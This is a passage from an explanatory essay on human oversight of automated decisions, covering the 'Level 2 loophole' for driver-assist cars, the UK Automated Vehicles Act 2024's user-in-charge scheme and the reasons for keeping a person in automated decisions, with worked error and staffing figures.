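A nominal supervisor can also keep a car outside the rules for self-driving vehicles. Koopman points out that many US state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only at SAE Level 3 and above. A car's level depends on what the manufacturer intends, and a Level 2 car with a supervisor looks much the same on the road as a Level 4 test car with a safety driver.

A company can therefore escape these laws by putting a person in the car and declaring that person responsible. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole". He thinks a company might try the same with a remote supervisor who watches ten cars at once, and who could give each car an average of only six seconds of attention per minute.

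He wants the rules for autonomous vehicles to cover both advanced Level 2 systems that people could easily confuse with Level 4 and any car that someone can control remotely. The first category is vague, and a broad definition could burden ordinary lane-keeping systems. The second is easier to check because a regulator can find out whether a car has a remote-control connection.

Koopman would also limit what manufacturers can blame on supervisors. If a car swerves or accelerates too suddenly for an ordinary driver to correct, he considers that a design defect, regardless of the instructions in the manual. To apply this standard, courts would need evidence of what ordinary drivers can correct.

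Under the EU's AI Act, a company's duties can depend on how it uses a system as well as what the system's developer intended. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a company that uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, can take on a provider's duties even if another company developed it.

### Shielding the person in the seat

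The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the driver's legal protection depend on whether the car needs watching. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously safely and legally, so a car that depends on a watchful driver does not qualify.

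In an authorised car, the person in the driving seat may be a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company responsible for the authorisation is accountable to the regulator. The user must still be insured and fit to drive. If someone is hurt, the insurer normally pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

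The user may still have to take over when the car signals, and their immunity then lasts only until a set period ends. The Act requires that period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and requires the car to deal safely with a user who does not respond. The government needs to set the length with slow drivers in mind, because the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 25.7 seconds to take over.

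Immunity would be dangerous in a Level 2 car because the driver would have less reason to watch a machine that still needs watching. The scheme therefore excludes these cars, and their drivers remain responsible. This leaves manufacturers some incentive to stay at Level 2, but the Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself. The government says it aims to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

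### Reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy

Some people would want a human to decide even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Someone who faces prison or the loss of a child may deserve to be heard by a person who understands what that means and who could change their mind. Others want somebody to answer for the decision. Crootof and colleagues include both among the roles that lawmakers may have in mind for a human, along with giving reasons, slowing a process down and simply preserving a job, which they call a "warm body" role. They want lawmakers to specify which role they mean, and the roles do make different demands:

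| Why a person is there | What the person needs | Do they have to watch the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| To catch its errors | Time, information and a way to recognise errors | Often |
| To respect the person affected | Time to listen and the power to change the outcome | No |
| To give reasons | Knowledge of what actually decided the case | No |
| To answer for the outcome | Control over whether and how the machine is used | No |
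| To slow the process down | The power to delay it | No |

Having a person make the decision, out of respect for the person affected, can lead to many more errors. If a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 95%, leaving 10,000 decisions to the person adds 400 errors, and the people harmed by those errors also deserve respect. The argument from dignity is therefore weak for factual questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. It is much stronger for deciding how much mercy an offender deserves, because that question may have no correct answer by which to count errors.

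Offering a human hearing on request adds fewer errors than having a human decide every case. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already lets people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result of some fully automated decisions. If 5% of the 10,000 people ask for a human decision, and their cases are no harder than the rest, there are 20 additional errors instead of 400. But people have to know that they can ask, and the official has to be willing to overrule the machine, because otherwise the claimant gets neither a more accurate decision nor a real hearing.

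Accountability requires control. Chiodo and colleagues find that when a person and a machine exchange many questions, it becomes easier to follow how they reached a result but harder to say who is responsible for it. When a person only gives a single approval at the end, it is easy to say who is responsible, but that person may know little about how the machine reached its answer. The law can instead hold responsible the managers who chose the system, its threshold and the size of its staff, since they had time to study the evidence and the power to act on it. The managers do not have to watch individual decisions, and a junior official who had a minute for each case no longer has to take the blame in their place.

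Legislators who require a human decision out of respect for the people affected also have to fund enough officials to make those decisions. If each hearing takes half an hour, an official can hold 16 in an eight-hour day, so 400 cases a day would need 25 officials. Fewer would be needed if the law grants hearings only to people who ask for them.
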